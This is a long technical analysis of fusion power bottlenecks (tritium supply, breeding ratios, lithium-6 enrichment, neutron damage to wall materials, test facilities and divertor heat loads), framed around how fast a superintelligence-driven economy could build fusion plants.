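Nearly all civilian tritium is a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors, the best known of which are Canada's CANDUs. Heavy water contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, and neutrons turn a little of the deuterium into tritium. *Tritium resources available for fusion reactors in the long term* (Kovari, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) puts the yield at about 0.23 kg per gigawatt of electricity for each year at full power.

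Most countries leave the tritium in the water. Ontario Power Generation (OPG) has to limit how much builds up in its reactors, so it extracts the tritium at its Darlington station. It says it stores the tritium in canisters in a concrete vault. Ontario holds almost all of the world's commercial tritium, according to *Ontario Investing $19.5 Million to Establish the Centre for Fusion Energy*, a page by provincial minister Peter Bethlenfalvy. South Korea also extracts tritium from its reactors.

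Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (CNL, 2025) estimated the civilian tritium stock at about 30 kg. Yearly production is roughly 2 kg, according to Nuclear Engineering International. About 5.5 per cent of tritium decays each year, so a 30 kg stock loses about 1.6 kg a year, and most new production only replaces that loss. At 2 kg a year, the stock would level off at about 36 kg even if nobody used any.

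The tritium stock will probably peak before 2030 and then decline as CANDU reactors retire and other users take more, according to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026). Kovari and colleagues estimated how much would remain in 2055, after ITER had finished with it, using an unofficial figure of 12.3 kg for ITER's total needs. If OPG were the only supplier, it would run out in 2049 in their pessimistic scenario, in which few reactors are refurbished to keep running. It would have 8.1 kg left in 2055 in the middle scenario and 16 kg in the optimistic one. They assumed that ITER would start burning tritium in 2036. The delay to 2039 means that tritium set aside for ITER will lose another 16 per cent to decay.

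This timing suits the fast scenarios, because a fusion plant that opened between 2029 and 2032 would buy tritium when the stock was near its peak, at least seven years before ITER needed its share. Later plants would face more competition. In September 2025 Ontario agreed to work towards supplying STEP, a British prototype power plant due in the early 2040s, according to Sydenham Current's *Ontario signs clean energy agreement with United Kingdom on fusion innovation* (2025).

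Price is not a serious obstacle for a first plant. At OPG's 2017 price of about $25,000 a gram, the whole 30 kg would be worth $750 million, much less than the cost of one large power plant. But OPG was selling only about 100 grams a year, so this price is a poor guide to what several buyers would pay if they all wanted kilograms at once. Meschini, Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of D-T fuel cycles*, expect the price to spike when the first plants start up and to fall once those plants have tritium to sell.

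### Why weapons programmes are not a ready reserve

Governments with nuclear weapons also make tritium, because a few grams of it increase the yield of a fission bomb. The United States makes its tritium by putting lithium-bearing rods into a commercial reactor owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Kovari and colleagues reported that one reactor produced about 450 grams a year and that a new licence would allow about 1.2 kg. An older government estimate put the cost at $40 million to $60 million per kilogram in 1999 dollars, well above OPG's price.

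Tritium in warheads decays at 5.5 per cent a year, so much of this output has to replace what is lost. The size of the military stock is secret. Canada does not sell tritium for weapons. One bomb needs 4 grams or less, so the 30 kg civilian stock would be enough for at least 7,500. Transferring tritium between civilian and military use would be politically difficult in either direction.

In *AI 2027*, the American government works closely with OpenBrain. A government that wanted fusion badly enough could release some of its military tritium, which might help start one or a few plants. Continued tritium production at about a kilogram a year would add much less than a growing fleet of fusion plants needs.

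### What a plant burns, and what it injects

Each D-T reaction releases 17.6 MeV, so a plant burns 56 kg of tritium per gigawatt of fusion power in a year at full power. At 1.1 GW, ARC would burn 62 kg a year, or 170 grams a day. If ARC bred no tritium, the world's civilian stock would last it about six months.

Confusing fusion power with electricity causes mistakes here too. CNL says a reactor generating 1 GW of electricity typically needs 50 to 60 kg of tritium a year, but that is the amount needed for 1 GW of fusion power. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* puts the requirement for 1 GW of electricity at about 160 kg a year, assuming it takes 2.8 GW of fusion power.

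The plant has to inject far more tritium than it burns, because most fuel ions drift out of the plasma before they fuse. Pumps then remove them along with the helium that fusion produces, which would otherwise build up and dilute the fuel. The pumps cannot easily take the helium and leave the tritium. ITER is expected to burn only 0.36 per cent of the tritium it injects. A common assumption for a power plant is 2 per cent. At that rate, *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping* (2024) points out, 49 of every 50 tritium atoms injected come back out unburned.

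Operators can burn a larger share of the tritium by pumping less, but more helium then stays in the plasma. *Modeling and analysis of the tritium fuel cycle* (Meschini, Ferry and colleagues, 2023) models ARC's fuel cycle and calculates that helium at 5 per cent of the electron density cuts fusion power by 19 per cent. In a pessimistic case, the plant burns about 1 per cent of its tritium at this concentration. If helium collects near the pumps as readily as it has in existing tokamaks, the share rises to between 5 and 10 per cent. The range is wide because nobody has measured the relevant physics in a burning plasma.

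The share of tritium that burns largely determines the start-up inventory, which is the tritium a plant needs on site before it can run on what it breeds. When the plant starts, the tritium in its exhaust is still in the clean-up and separation equipment, and newly bred tritium is still in the blanket. Until both reach the fuel store, the plant runs on delivered tritium. It also needs a reserve in case some of the equipment fails.

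The table below applies a simplified version of Meschini and colleagues' model to a plant with the same power as ARC, 1.1 GW. It assumes that bred tritium takes a day to reach the store. As in their standard case, the reserve keeps the plant running for 24 hours if a quarter of the fuel system stops.

| Share of injected tritium that burns | Processing time | Injected per day | In processing | In blanket and extraction | Reserve | Start-up inventory |
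|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 hour | 3.4 kg | 0.14 kg | 0.18 kg | 0.84 kg | 1.2 kg |
| 2% | 4 hours | 8.4 kg | 1.4 kg | 0.18 kg | 2.1 kg | 3.7 kg |
| 1% | 12 hours | 16.9 kg | 8.4 kg | 0.18 kg | 4.2 kg | 12.8 kg |

For comparison, an earlier American test system, the Tritium Systems Test Assembly, took 24 hours to process its tritium.

Published estimates vary even more widely. Kovari and colleagues found figures from 0.5 to 18 kg in the literature. At the low end, *MANTA* (2024), a pilot plant design, needs 440 grams. *Yinsen* (2026), a design for a smaller tokamak that could power ships, needs 0.43 grams per megawatt of fusion power, or 470 grams at ARC's size. At the high end, *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) models an ARC-like plant that needs at least 10 kg to keep its full power with ordinary fuel.

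Much of this difference comes from choices about reserves and processing. MANTA's reserve is 75 grams, which would last 13 minutes in an ARC-sized plant that burned 2 per cent of its fuel and recycled none. A designer who trusts the equipment can accept so small a reserve, but operators of a first plant may not, because nobody has yet run a complete tritium fuel cycle at this scale.

### Breeding tritium from lithium

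When a nucleus of lithium-6 in the blanket absorbs a neutron, it splits into tritium and helium and releases 4.8 MeV. Lithium-7, which makes up 92.5 per cent of natural lithium, also yields tritium, but only if the neutron arrives with more than 2.5 MeV. That reaction also releases a neutron, which can breed more tritium.

One fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and frees one neutron, so a blanket in which lithium-6 captured every neutron would have a tritium breeding ratio of 1. Real blankets fall short because steel absorbs some neutrons and others escape through gaps for heating systems and exhaust. Each centimetre of steel in the wall facing the plasma lowers the ratio by 7 to 10 per cent, according to *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (Ward, Pearson and colleagues, 2026).

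Designers make up for these losses with a neutron multiplier, usually beryllium or lead. A fast neutron that hits one of these nuclei can knock out a second neutron. All D-T power plants depend on multiplication of some kind, according to *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025). ARC would surround its vacuum vessel with a tank of molten salt containing lithium and beryllium, so almost every neutron would have to pass through it.

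A ratio of 1 is not enough, because some tritium decays in storage, some leaks or lodges in the plant's metal, and the operator wants a surplus for the next plant. For ARC-class plants, *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024) quotes a required ratio of 1.012 to 1.113. Meschini and colleagues consider a ratio below 1.1 very achievable, 1.1 to 1.2 challenging but reasonable, and above 1.3 highly unlikely.

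Other researchers are less optimistic. In *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) calculated that a demonstration plant would need a tritium breeding ratio of 1.82 if it burned as small a fraction of its fuel as ITER will. They concluded that existing physics and technology could not meet such a plant's fuelling requirements. In *Outlining Tritium Fuel Cycle Design and Modeling*, a poster for the company Thea Energy, Tang, Pasmann and Swanson (2025) say a plant cannot be self-sufficient in tritium if it burns less than about 2 per cent of it. Meschini and colleagues think 0.5 to 1 per cent could be enough, but only for a plant that runs more than 70 per cent of the time, processes its exhaust within four hours, and sends part of that exhaust straight back to the fuel injectors.

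The disagreement is partly about the type of plant. *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* (2021) quotes Abdou and colleagues' conclusion and argues that stellarators, which hold the plasma with twisted magnets and need no current in it, could avoid some of these problems. They can do without much of the heating equipment that takes up space in a tokamak's blanket, and their walls can be thinner.

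One plant could still run with a breeding ratio slightly below 1. If ARC ran 80 per cent of the year and bred 90 per cent of the tritium it burned, it would have to buy 4.9 kg a year. That would cost $123 million at OPG's 2017 price, while the plant's electricity would sell for about $280 million at $100 per megawatt-hour. Such a plant could pass the one-plant test, but five of them would use up the civilian tritium stock in little more than a year.

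### How fast a fleet could fuel itself

Once a plant breeds more tritium than it burns, the surplus can start other plants. The growth limit follows from two lines of arithmetic:

yearly surplus = (breeding ratio − 1) × yearly burn − 0.056 × tritium stock

years to fuel one more plant = start-up inventory ÷ yearly surplus

The factor 0.056 is tritium's decay rate, and the stock is roughly the start-up inventory. For a 1.1 GW machine, the formulas give the following.

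| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding ratio | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Share of the year running | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Start-up inventory | 1 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |
| Burned per year | 49.3 kg | 30.8 kg | 18.5 kg |
| Bred beyond the burn | 2.47 kg | 1.54 kg | 0.37 kg |
| Lost to decay | 0.06 kg | 0.17 kg | 0.28 kg |
| Yearly surplus | 2.41 kg | 1.37 kg | 0.09 kg |
| Time to fuel one more plant | 5 months | 2.2 years | 56 years |
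| Plants that 30 kg could start | 30 | 10 | 6 |

The unfavourable case is worse than 56 years, because the tritium a plant saves for its successor also decays. With a surplus of 0.09 kg a year, the stock would level off at 1.6 kg and never reach 5 kg. Four such plants pooling their surplus would need 28 years to fuel a fifth. At this rate, today's heavy-water reactors make as much spare tritium as 22 fusion plants would.

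Small improvements to the unfavourable case greatly shorten the time a plant needs to fuel another. Raising only the breeding ratio, to 1.05, would cut the wait to about ten years, while running 80 per cent of the time instead would cut it to nine. Reducing only the start-up inventory, to 1 kg, would bring it down to three and a half years, because the plant would have less tritium to accumulate and would lose less to decay. In their 2024 slides, Meschini and colleagues also find that the start-up inventory is the main influence on how fast fusion can grow. They warn that reserves could approach zero if each plant needs more than 5 kg.

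The published designs with small tritium inventories therefore also have the shortest doubling times. MANTA could fuel another plant every six months, and Yinsen could double its inventory in 69 days. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical review, cites earlier calculations by Sawan and Abdou in which a plant could sustain itself only with a breeding ratio of at least 1.15, more than 5 per cent of its tritium burned and a doubling time of more than four years. Estimates have improved since then because researchers understand better how fuel re-enters the plasma and have found ways to recycle it faster. Experiments have contributed little, since no machine has yet bred its own fuel.

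For the fleet test, supplying 1 per cent of American electricity takes 16 ARC-type plants running 80 per cent of the time. In the favourable case they need 16 kg to start, so the existing stock would be enough if its owners sold it all to fusion companies. Ten per cent would take 157 plants. The stock could start 30, and their combined surplus of 72 kg a year would take about 21 months to fuel the other 127. If every new plant started up as soon as it had its fuel and added its own surplus, the wait would fall to about eight months. In the unfavourable case each plant generates less, so 1 per cent takes 42 plants and 210 kg, seven times the stock. A scenario with a large fleet soon after superintelligence therefore has to assume something close to the favourable case.

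### Ways round the shortage

Plants could start on deuterium alone. Some deuterium reactions produce tritium, and their neutrons breed more, so the operator can gradually enrich the fuel until it reaches the usual half-and-half mix of deuterium and tritium. Kovari and colleagues simulated a plant that started with 10 per cent tritium and took 3.8 years to reach full power. Starting with 1 per cent took 6.8 years, during which fusion power rose from 44 MW to about 2,400 MW. The plasma has to stay stable at every step, and each step has its own heating requirement.

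Starting up without tritium costs far more than buying it, as long as it is on sale. For a $30 billion plant, interest and electricity during the 3.8 years came to about $6 billion. This saved 3 kg of tritium, worth $75 million at OPG's price, at a cost of about $2 billion per kilogram. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) dismisses tritium-free start-up as theoretical and impractical.

That judgement depends on interest rates, which might matter less than time in a robot economy. Kovari and colleagues assumed the plant would run only 30 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the 3.8 years would shrink to about 1.3. One or two plants could start this way and then breed tritium for others, so a shortage could delay fusion by a year or two but not prevent it. The strong external heating would still have to exist, and the blanket would have to work from the first day.

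Making more tritium in fission reactors looks like a better option. CANDU reactors already contain steel control rods that operators can replace with lithium-bearing ones. Kovari and colleagues estimate that this would add 0.13 kg a year per reactor, about as much as already forms in the heavy water, or 0.4 kg if the operator refuelled more often. Adding lithium-6 to the heavy water would yield another 0.05 kg. The American rods produce more. If twenty ordinary reactors, less than a quarter of the American total, each made the 1.2 kg a year that the new licence allows, they would yield 24 kg a year.

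The obstacles are mostly regulatory and political. Some specifications of the American rods are classified, tritium seeps from the rods into the cooling water, and a plant using 2,500 rods produces about 24 per cent more spent fuel. The facility that extracts the tritium cost nearly $500 million. A government in a hurry could remove most of these obstacles by decree, but it would still have to make the rods, wait while they were irradiated in a reactor and build more extraction plants. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, has already urged Canada, South Korea and Romania to consider raising their tritium output. It also describes extracting tritium from nuclear waste, if that proves viable.

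Some companies aim to avoid the problem by design. Helion's eventual helium-3 fuel would need no breeding blanket. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the British company First Light Fusion expects its laser-type plant, FLARE, to breed a surplus of 25 kg of tritium a year while generating 333 MW of electricity. If the plant converts about 40 per cent of its fusion power into electricity for sale, that implies a breeding ratio of about 1.5. This is not impossible, because breeding material can surround a laser target more completely than it can a tokamak, but the estimate is the company's own and the plant has not been built.

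### The lithium-6 problem

Only 7.5 per cent of natural lithium is lithium-6, and most blanket designs need lithium enriched to between 60 and 90 per cent. A plant consumes only about 100 kg of lithium-6 a year per gigawatt, but it has to fill its blanket before it starts. Ward and colleagues estimate that a demonstration plant would need about 50 tonnes. They allow 100 tonnes for a one-gigawatt commercial plant, because one blanket would be in use while another was being reprocessed. One of them, Richard Pearson, has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Kyoto Fusioneering, which develops blankets.

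The only method that has separated lithium isotopes on an industrial scale relies on lithium-6 binding to mercury slightly more readily than lithium-7 does. Between 1953 and 1963, the American government's Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used 11,000 tonnes of mercury to make about 100 tonnes of lithium-6 for bombs. About a tenth of the mercury escaped, and the pollution was so severe that the United States banned the process. China, Russia and North Korea still use it for weapons. Civilian production capacity is close to zero, and small amounts of lithium-6 sell for about $50,000 a kilogram.

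At Y-12's pace, one commercial plant would need a decade of output. The 16 plants in the 1 per cent fleet would need 800 tonnes of enriched lithium even at 50 tonnes each. Producing that in two years with the mercury process would take 120,000 to 400,000 tonnes of mercury, and the world mines about 2,000 tonnes a year. The lithium supply is a much firmer limit than the tritium stock, which could start all 16 plants in the favourable case. Enriched lithium is also subject to export controls because it can be used in thermonuclear weapons.

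Cost matters less than quantity. At $5,000 a kilogram, 100 tonnes would add $500 million, about a quarter of the price that Ward and colleagues assume for a gigawatt-scale plant.

The other methods include lasers, ring-shaped molecules called crown ethers, and algae, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one at scale. The engineers who proposed an improved version of the mercury process say it could supply a European demonstration plant by 2045. The British government is funding six companies to develop alternatives. AI might help a great deal with the chemistry of finding a good separation method, which is largely a cognitive bottleneck, but building the separation plants is a fabrication bottleneck.

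Designers could also avoid the problem entirely by using natural lithium, but this would lower the breeding ratio. In one European design, enrichment to 60 per cent raises the ratio by about a quarter, so without enrichment a ratio of 1.15 would drop to about 0.92. Plants with very thin walls, or none, lose fewer neutrons and might be able to use natural lithium. Ward and colleagues name First Light, General Fusion, Zap Energy and Renaissance Fusion among the companies whose designs could do so, though none of them has shown its concept works.

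### What design can improve, and what needs a working blanket

Better design could greatly reduce the start-up inventory. The share of fuel burned depends on the behaviour of the plasma edge and the pumps, and faster processing depends on chemical engineering that people already understand fairly well. According to *Yinsen*, the equipment that separates tritium from deuterium and ordinary hydrogen deserves the most attention because it holds more of the start-up inventory than any other part. Metal-foil pumps could let hydrogen through, hold back the helium, and return up to 90 per cent of the unburned fuel without sending it through the separation plant. In the ARC-like model that needed 10 kg, aligning the spins of the fuel nuclei to raise the reaction rate by 5 per cent cut the requirement to about a tenth. It is not yet known whether nuclei would stay aligned in a plasma that hot.

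Engineers can test much of this outside a fusion machine. CNL is working on UNITY-2, a facility for testing the fuel cycle, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's LIBRA experiment breeds tritium in molten salt. Such work needs kilograms of equipment and grams of tritium, so it could move quickly with more staff or with AI direction. It could also settle basic data such as how tritium dissolves in ARC's salt and moves through it, where measurements differ by several orders of magnitude.

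The breeding ratio of a whole plant is harder to establish in advance. Neutron calculations are good, but a difference of only a few per cent in the ratio separates a fleet that grows from one that stalls. At 1.1 GW, a ratio of 1.05 produces 5 grams more tritium a day than a ratio of 1.02. A plant that burns 2 per cent of its fuel circulates more than 8 kg of tritium a day, so operators would have to detect a gain of 0.06 per cent in the daily flow. They would probably need months of steady running to be sure of it, and a superintelligence using the same instruments would need almost as long.

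The required ratio also rises as the plant ages, because neutrons create defects in metal that trap tritium. In 2024 slides, Meschini and colleagues estimated that this trapping raises the ratio by 3 per cent and the start-up inventory by 20 per cent. A blanket that achieved 1.05 would then support fleet growth about as slowly as one that achieved 1.02 without trapping. When workers replace a damaged part, they also have to recover the tritium inside it, and the usual cleaning methods do not free tritium from the deepest traps. The defects build up as the metal is exposed to neutrons, so a plant that has run for only a month cannot show this build-up.

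## How long walls, blankets and exhaust systems take to test

The neutrons that create tritium traps in a plant's metal also weaken the metal. Engineers can calculate how many neutrons will pass through a wall in a year, but they know much less about how the wall will behave afterwards, because no machine has exposed materials to fusion neutrons at a power plant's rate for months.

### What fast neutrons do to steel and tungsten

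A D-T neutron travels about 10 centimetres through a solid before it hits a nucleus. In a head-on collision it can give an iron nucleus almost 1 MeV. The struck atom knocks its neighbours out of place, and they displace others. By the standard formula, 100 keV lost in these collisions between atoms displaces about 1,000 atoms. Most of them drop back into an empty place within trillionths of a second. Displacements per atom (dpa) includes those that drop back, so it measures the dose a metal has received rather than the damage that remains.

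Small clusters of displaced atoms obstruct the internal slipping that lets steel bend, so the steel becomes harder and more brittle. The empty places the atoms leave behind gather into voids, and the steel swells. Fast neutrons also knock helium nuclei out of iron and other atoms. Helium does not dissolve in metal, so it collects in bubbles, which weaken the boundaries between the steel's crystals and help voids grow.

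Tungsten covers the surfaces that face the plasma because of its high melting point, about 3,400 degrees. It is brittle when cool, and neutron damage makes it more brittle. Neutrons also turn some of it into rhenium and osmium, so it conducts heat less well. *Decoupling Strain-Rate Sensitivity and Deformation Length Scale Effects in Neutron-Irradiated Tungsten* (2026) describes tungsten crystals that spent 208 full-power days at 900 degrees in a fission reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. By the end, 1.2 per cent of their atoms were rhenium.

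### Why fission reactors are an imperfect substitute

Steel can already reach a high dpa in a fission reactor, but fission neutrons have less energy than fusion neutrons. A typical fission neutron has about 2 MeV and can give an iron atom at most 0.14 MeV. Few fission neutrons have enough energy to eject helium nuclei from atoms in the steel. Steel in a fusion plant would gain roughly 10 helium atoms per million atoms for each dpa, compared with less than 1 in most fission tests, so a fission sample with the right dpa has far too little helium. Experimenters can add nickel or boron to produce more helium, but this changes the steel they are testing.

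For tungsten, the larger error is that fission reactors produce more rhenium than fusion would. They contain many slow neutrons, and tungsten readily absorbs these and turns into rhenium. In the Petten experiment, a neighbouring sample happened to absorb many of the slow neutrons, which made the test more like fusion.

According to *Damage dose dependence of deuterium retention in high-temperature self-ion irradiated tungsten* (2026), firing tungsten ions into tungsten reaches high doses in a relatively short time and produces a pattern of collisions similar to that from neutrons, without changing the metal's composition. But the ions damage only a layer a few micrometres deep. Defects also have less time to move and heal than they would in a power plant, so researchers have to correct for the dose rate.

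Some effects of damage level off early, which reduces the need for long tests. In one set of ion experiments, the amount of deuterium trapped in tungsten stopped rising at about 0.1 dpa, a dose a plant's wall would receive within days or weeks. Swelling and helium build up over much longer periods.

### From wall load to years of exposure

The neutron wall load is the power that neutrons carry through each square metre of wall. Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, use about 10 dpa for each megawatt-year per square metre, which gives

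years at full power = dose ÷ (10 × wall load)

| Neutron wall load | Dose per full-power year | Time to 20 dpa | Time to 50 dpa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW/m² | 5 dpa | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1 MW/m² | 10 dpa | 2 years | 5 years |
| 2 MW/m² | 20 dpa | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 3 MW/m² | 30 dpa | 8 months | 20 months |

Designs for particular machines roughly agree with this rule. For DEMO, Europe's planned demonstration plant, *The TRL approach and the role of different nuclear facilities* (Aiello, 2025) gives a peak of 10.6 dpa per full-power year at 1.1 MW/m².

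Reaching a given dose takes longer than the operating time alone because plants do not run continuously. Federici (2023) lists a target of 20 dpa for DEMO, and then 50. Aiello expects DEMO to run at most 30 per cent of the time, so its most exposed steel would take about six years to reach 20 dpa and 16 years to reach 50. ARC has more power for its size. Its dimensions suggest roughly 300 square metres of wall, which would put its wall load close to 3 MW/m². If it ran almost continuously, its wall would pass 20 dpa within the first year.

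### Where the data could come from

The most advanced project for testing fusion materials is IFMIF-DONES, near Granada in Spain. An accelerator will fire a 5 MW beam of deuterium nuclei into a stream of liquid lithium, which will release about 10¹⁵ neutrons per square centimetre per second. *Overview of IFMIF/EVEDA project and DONES Programme* (Ibarra and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a sample holder that could stay in place for two and a half years and reach 53 displacements per atom (dpa), or about 21 dpa a year. Some of the neutrons will have energies of up to 55 MeV, so the source will not match fusion exactly.

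Its opening date is uncertain. El Español's *Ferrovial, FCC y Añil construirán el primer centro de experimentación de fusión* (2026) put the opening at the end of 2029, when reporting in January that a consortium had won the €174 million building contract. Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion agency, has said it could be operational by 2034. Builders started on the main building in August 2026, on schedule, according to Europa Press' *DONES actualiza el acceso a nuevos observadores al proyecto de materiales*.

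The later date looks more realistic, because the accelerator still needs much development. A prototype at Rokkasho in Japan produced its first deuterium beam in 2019. By June 2024 it had run at close to full current for 8.75 per cent of the time, in runs of about a minute, and could not do more because the parts that feed in radio power overheated. DONES needs a continuous beam at eight times the energy. If it opens in 2034, the first samples would reach 20 dpa in 2035 and 50 dpa in 2036 or 2037. Opening at the end of 2029 would bring both dates forward by about four years.

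European researchers also propose a volumetric neutron source (VNS), a small tokamak that would expose whole components to neutrons. *Progress in the concept development of the VNS* (Bachmann, Siccinio and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that would make 38 MW of fusion power, consume 165 MW of electricity and burn less than a kilogram of bought tritium a year. A year of continuous running at full power would cause 3.6 dpa of damage in steel. Aiello assumes the machine would run 40 per cent of the time, so reaching 20 dpa would take 14 years.

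The VNS is still a concept. *Physics basis of a Volumetric Neutron Source (VNS) for component testing* (Siccinio, 2026) reported in June that the first simple calculations of its performance had been inaccurate and that the team needed more detailed simulations. A superintelligence could do this work quickly, and robots might build the machine in a few years and run it with fewer stops. But even with no stops, it would need five and a half years to reach 20 dpa.

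ITER and SPARC will produce strong neutron fluxes, but only in pulses. A full-power SPARC pulse would give the wall about five millionths of a dpa, assuming 140 MW of fusion power for 10 seconds and 65 square metres of wall. Reaching 20 dpa would take nearly four million pulses.

| Facility | Neutron flux (per cm² per second) | Dose in steel | Start | Time to 20 dpa | Time to 50 dpa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
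| Fission test reactors | up to 10¹⁵ | 3 to 10 dpa a year | Running now | 2 to 7 years | 5 to 17 years |
| DONES | about 10¹⁵ | about 21 dpa a year | End of 2029 or 2034 | 1 year | 2.4 years |
| VNS | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 dpa a year | No firm date | 14 years | 35 years |
| ITER test modules | 3.2 × 10¹⁴, in pulses | 0.035 dpa in the first phase | 2039 for D-T | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| SPARC | about 7 × 10¹⁴, in pulses (estimate) | 0.000005 dpa a pulse | 2027 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

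### Blankets

No breeding blanket has yet run at scale in a fusion machine. The abstract of MLZ's talk *Testing Needs for the Development and Qualification of Fusion Breeding Blankets* (July 2025) makes the stronger claim that "no fusion blanket has ever been built or tested." The closest so far is a small mock-up at JET. Researchers measured the tritium it produced during JET's second D-T campaign, according to a study cited in *Neutron-source fidelity for laser-driven D--D lithium-blanket tritium-breeding tests* (2026).

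In October 2026, Europe's two test blanket modules for ITER were still going through design consolidation, safety work and manufacturing trials, according to Zmitko's *Current Status of the European TBM Project* (2026).

ITER will test four modules at a time, each attached to its own cooling and tritium systems. Giancarli (2025), in *The ITER TBM Program*, expects each module to make at most 15 to 25 milligrams of tritium a day, whereas DEMO's blanket would have to make about 350 grams a day. But the modules use the steels and internal designs that their developers intend for power plants. In the early campaigns, electric heaters will make up for the missing neutron heat.

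ITER's modules will receive only 0.035 displacements per atom (dpa) over roughly ten years of D-T campaigns. A possible second phase would add about 3 dpa, but Aiello notes that ITER has not confirmed it. Giancarli says the programme does not aim to study neutron damage, which requires 50 dpa or more and belongs in other facilities.

Even if SPARC had a blanket, its pulses would be too short for a proper test. According to Giancarli, a blanket module typically takes 80 to 100 seconds to warm up, and its tritium flows take a few thousand seconds to settle. BEST's planned blanket tests could produce useful data before ITER's do.

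Aiello measures progress with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a proven system). He puts today's blankets at about level 4. Level 6 requires a working prototype tested at 3 to 5 dpa, level 7 a full module at 5 to 10 dpa, and level 8 whole blanket segments at 10 to 50 dpa. He argues that blankets could reach levels 7 and 8 before DEMO only if they are tested in a VNS. His employer, EUROfusion, is designing the VNS and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the doses in his tables support it if each level must be reached before the next.

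### The exhaust

Much of the heat that escapes from the plasma follows the magnetic field to the divertor in a layer typically only a few millimetres thick at the plasma's edge, so it lands on narrow rings of tungsten.

ITER's engineers designed its divertor for 10 MW per square metre in steady operation and 20 for brief periods. For comparison, the Sun's surface radiates about 63 MW per square metre. Whyte and colleagues also treat about 10 MW per square metre as the likely limit on the power a plant can pass through its wall.

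The table shows what would happen if all the plasma's heat reached the divertor and spread over rings with a combined width of 10 centimetres, which is a generous assumption. For ARC and DEMO it counts only the heat from helium nuclei.

| Machine | Heat in the plasma | Load on the divertor | Share to remove first to stay at 10 MW/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNS | 58 MW | 34 MW/m² | 71% |
| ITER | 150 MW | 38 MW/m² | 74% |
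| ARC | 220 MW | 76 MW/m² | 87% |
| DEMO | 400 MW | 80 MW/m² | 87% |

Operators can remove the heat by injecting a gas such as neon or krypton, which makes the edge of the plasma radiate it over the whole wall. If the plasma in front of the divertor cools enough, it nearly stops touching the metal, which physicists call detachment. Too much gas dilutes the fuel and cools the core, so plant designs depend on operators holding a fairly narrow range of conditions for months.

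Existing tokamaks can put about 10 MW per square metre on their divertors, but usually only for seconds, and their longest runs use far less power. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes with about 2 MW of heating, roughly a hundredth of what ARC's divertor and walls would have to handle.

Bachmann and colleagues warn that a loss of detachment in the VNS could damage the divertor. They expect operators to detect it reliably and switch off the beams that heat the plasma. This suits the VNS, because the beams supply 42 of its 58 MW. It would help ARC much less, because most of the heat there would come from fusion, so operators would have to stop the reaction.

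Repeated heating also wears out the divertor. ITER's suppliers had to show that sample tiles could survive 5,000 cycles at 10 MW per square metre, and did so using electron beams. At 90 pulses a day, ARC would go through 5,000 cycles in eight weeks. Test stands can run cycles much faster than a plant, so the bottleneck is mainly fabrication. But those tests used undamaged tungsten, and nobody has tested tiles that have also taken a plant's full dose of fusion neutrons.

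### Could simulation replace exposure?

The best argument for a fast scenario is that neutron damage follows known physics. If a computer could calculate how neutrons change a metal, a superintelligence could choose a good alloy without waiting years for test results.

Researchers already simulate damage in stages. Quantum calculations give the forces between a few hundred atoms. Machine-learned potentials, which are formulas fitted to those calculations, let researchers simulate millions of atoms at close to the same accuracy. Other models then follow groups of defects over much longer times.

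The methods work best for pure metals and for the first instants after a collision. *Parameter-free prediction of irradiation defect structures in tungsten at room temperature* (2025) reports a model that predicts the defects without parameters fitted to the experiment. *Atomistic and experimental study of microstructural evolution in nanocrystalline iron* (2025) pairs atom-by-atom simulation with experiments on irradiated iron with very fine crystals.

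A plant's wall is much harder to simulate. It is hot, so defects move and combine in more ways. It contains chromium, carbon, welds, helium and hydrogen, and its composition changes as neutrons convert some atoms into others. A machine-learned potential is reliable only for mixtures similar to those in its training data, so each new mixture needs more quantum calculations. A simulation of individual atoms also typically covers only nanoseconds, and a year is about 3 × 10¹⁶ nanoseconds. Models that cover longer periods simplify the physics in ways that need checking.

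More computing power and better theory could fix much of this, and AI may already be good enough to help. Progress would still be limited by the time it takes to check the result physically. *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source* (2014) lists calibrating models and substitute tests, and finding unexpected effects, among the purposes of a fusion neutron source. A model that correctly predicted the results at 5 and 10 dpa before anyone measured them would deserve some trust at 20. Samples in DONES take about six months to reach 10 dpa.

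Parallel testing saves time without shortening any single exposure. Three rounds of alloys, each tested to 50 dpa in DONES, would take more than seven years if engineers waited for each round to finish before choosing the next. Testing all the candidates together would take two and a half years, if there were enough room in the beam.

Aiello objects that skipping stages hides "unknown unknowns", the failures that appear only when heat, neutrons, magnetic fields and flowing coolant act together. He adds that failures in large machines cost far more to fix. But his argument depends on how expensive a failure is, and a robot economy that could rebuild a blanket in weeks might reasonably accept more failures than a European research programme can.

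### Swapping parts often

Fusion companies can manage without a wall that lasts for decades if they replace a plant's inner parts as these approach a dose that engineers trust. They can then learn from the old parts, which in effect makes the first plant the test facility. *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), an American research plan, lists early operation of a pilot plant as one way to get this data, but warns of significant risk in installing a blanket without any earlier irradiation tests. ARC's design suits this approach because its molten-salt blanket can be drained out of the way and cannot suffer the radiation damage that wears out solid parts, so workers mainly have to replace the vessel.

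The price is time spent idle. Whyte and colleagues calculate the largest share of the year a plant can run as

share of time running = running time ÷ (running time + replacement time)
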